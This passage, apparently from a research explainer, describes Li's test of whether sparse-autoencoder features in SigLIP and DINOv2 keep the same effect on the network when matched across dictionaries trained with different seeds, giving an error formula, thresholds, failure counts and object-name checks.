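Li also trained SAEs on random vectors with the same variances and correlations as the real tokens. When Li matched features into these dictionaries, none of the 2,560 pairs passed on SigLIP and one of 2,560 passed on DINOv2. So the agreement between real dictionaries depends on more than the tokens' variances and correlations.

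### What the transfer test adds to the similarity of atoms

Two atoms can point in the same direction while their features respond to different patches. To take this into account, Li compares what the two features add to the tokens at the layer where the SAEs were trained. Let $c$ be the cosine between the atoms, $\rho$ the cosine between the two features' lists of activations over all tokens, and $r$ the length of the second list divided by the length of the first. The squared difference between their contributions, relative to the squared size of the first one, is

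$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho.$$

Li's limit for a pass is 0.25. A value of 1 is as bad as making no second edit at all.

| Atom cosine $c$ | Activation cosine $\rho$ | Strength ratio $r$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.98 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.02 |

Only the pair in the top row passes. The bottom row closely resembles sixteen atoms on a circle, with the second dictionary rotated by half a step. All sixteen atoms have a match in the second dictionary at the usual threshold of 0.7, but removing a feature's match approximates removing the feature itself no better than removing nothing.

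Such mismatches occur in real networks. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed the output test. Stricter thresholds, which Li fitted on a separate set of SAEs, predict the outcome much better: 0.96 for the atoms and 0.71 for the encoder weights. This rule was wrong for 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs, depending on the network and layer, while the formula above was wrong for 23 to 34. In the DINOv2 layer 6 experiment, the formula was also about a hundred times faster than running the later layers, so it can screen large numbers of pairs.

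A few pairs still need the full test because later layers can amplify a small difference between their contributions. For one pair in layer 11 of DINOv2, the difference was 0.178 within the layer but grew to 0.451 at the output, and it stayed above the limit on a third set of images.

Simple feature splitting is not the usual reason for these failures. If a second SAE had merely split "dog ears" into floppy and pointed ears, removing both parts together would reproduce the original edit. Li tested this by fitting a weighted sum of all the features in the second SAE to the original feature's contribution. In each setting, at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 pairs without a close match passed this test.

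Shifted tiles would fail this test. Suppose a feature covers half of one tile and half of its neighbour in the second dictionary. The best weighted sum uses both tiles at half strength, which leaves an error of about 0.5, twice the limit. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit the possibility that the second dictionary doesn't contain the failed features in any form. Comparing the subspaces around those features would help distinguish the two explanations.

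A successful transfer does not show that a feature's label is correct or that the feature is important. Li scales each comparison to the size of the first effect, so a tiny effect can pass as easily as a large one. In layer 6 of DINOv2, the inclusion criterion and the reported margin above it allow an effect as small as 0.13% of the output's length.

Li had also planned to check whether matched features keep their object names. A feature received a name if one category of labelled objects covered at least half of its activation. Only 3 to 65 of the 640 sampled features in each setting qualified, and for the typical feature the best category covered 8% to 10%. In the few pairs where both features had names, the names almost always agreed, even when the ablation failed to carry over (29 of 30 pairs across the three settings). A new dictionary may therefore have a feature with the same object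 name but no feature with the same effect on the network. The object labels do not cover parts or textures, so it is unclear how often other kinds of names would return.

The transfer test could be applied to the graffiti example. Researchers would train a second SAE on layer 9, find the closest match to the graffiti feature and ablate it on the same photographs. If the network then mistook graffiti for freight cars no more often than after the original ablation, the correction would not depend on one particular dictionary. Repeating this for every node and edge would show how much of a circuit survives a change of seed.
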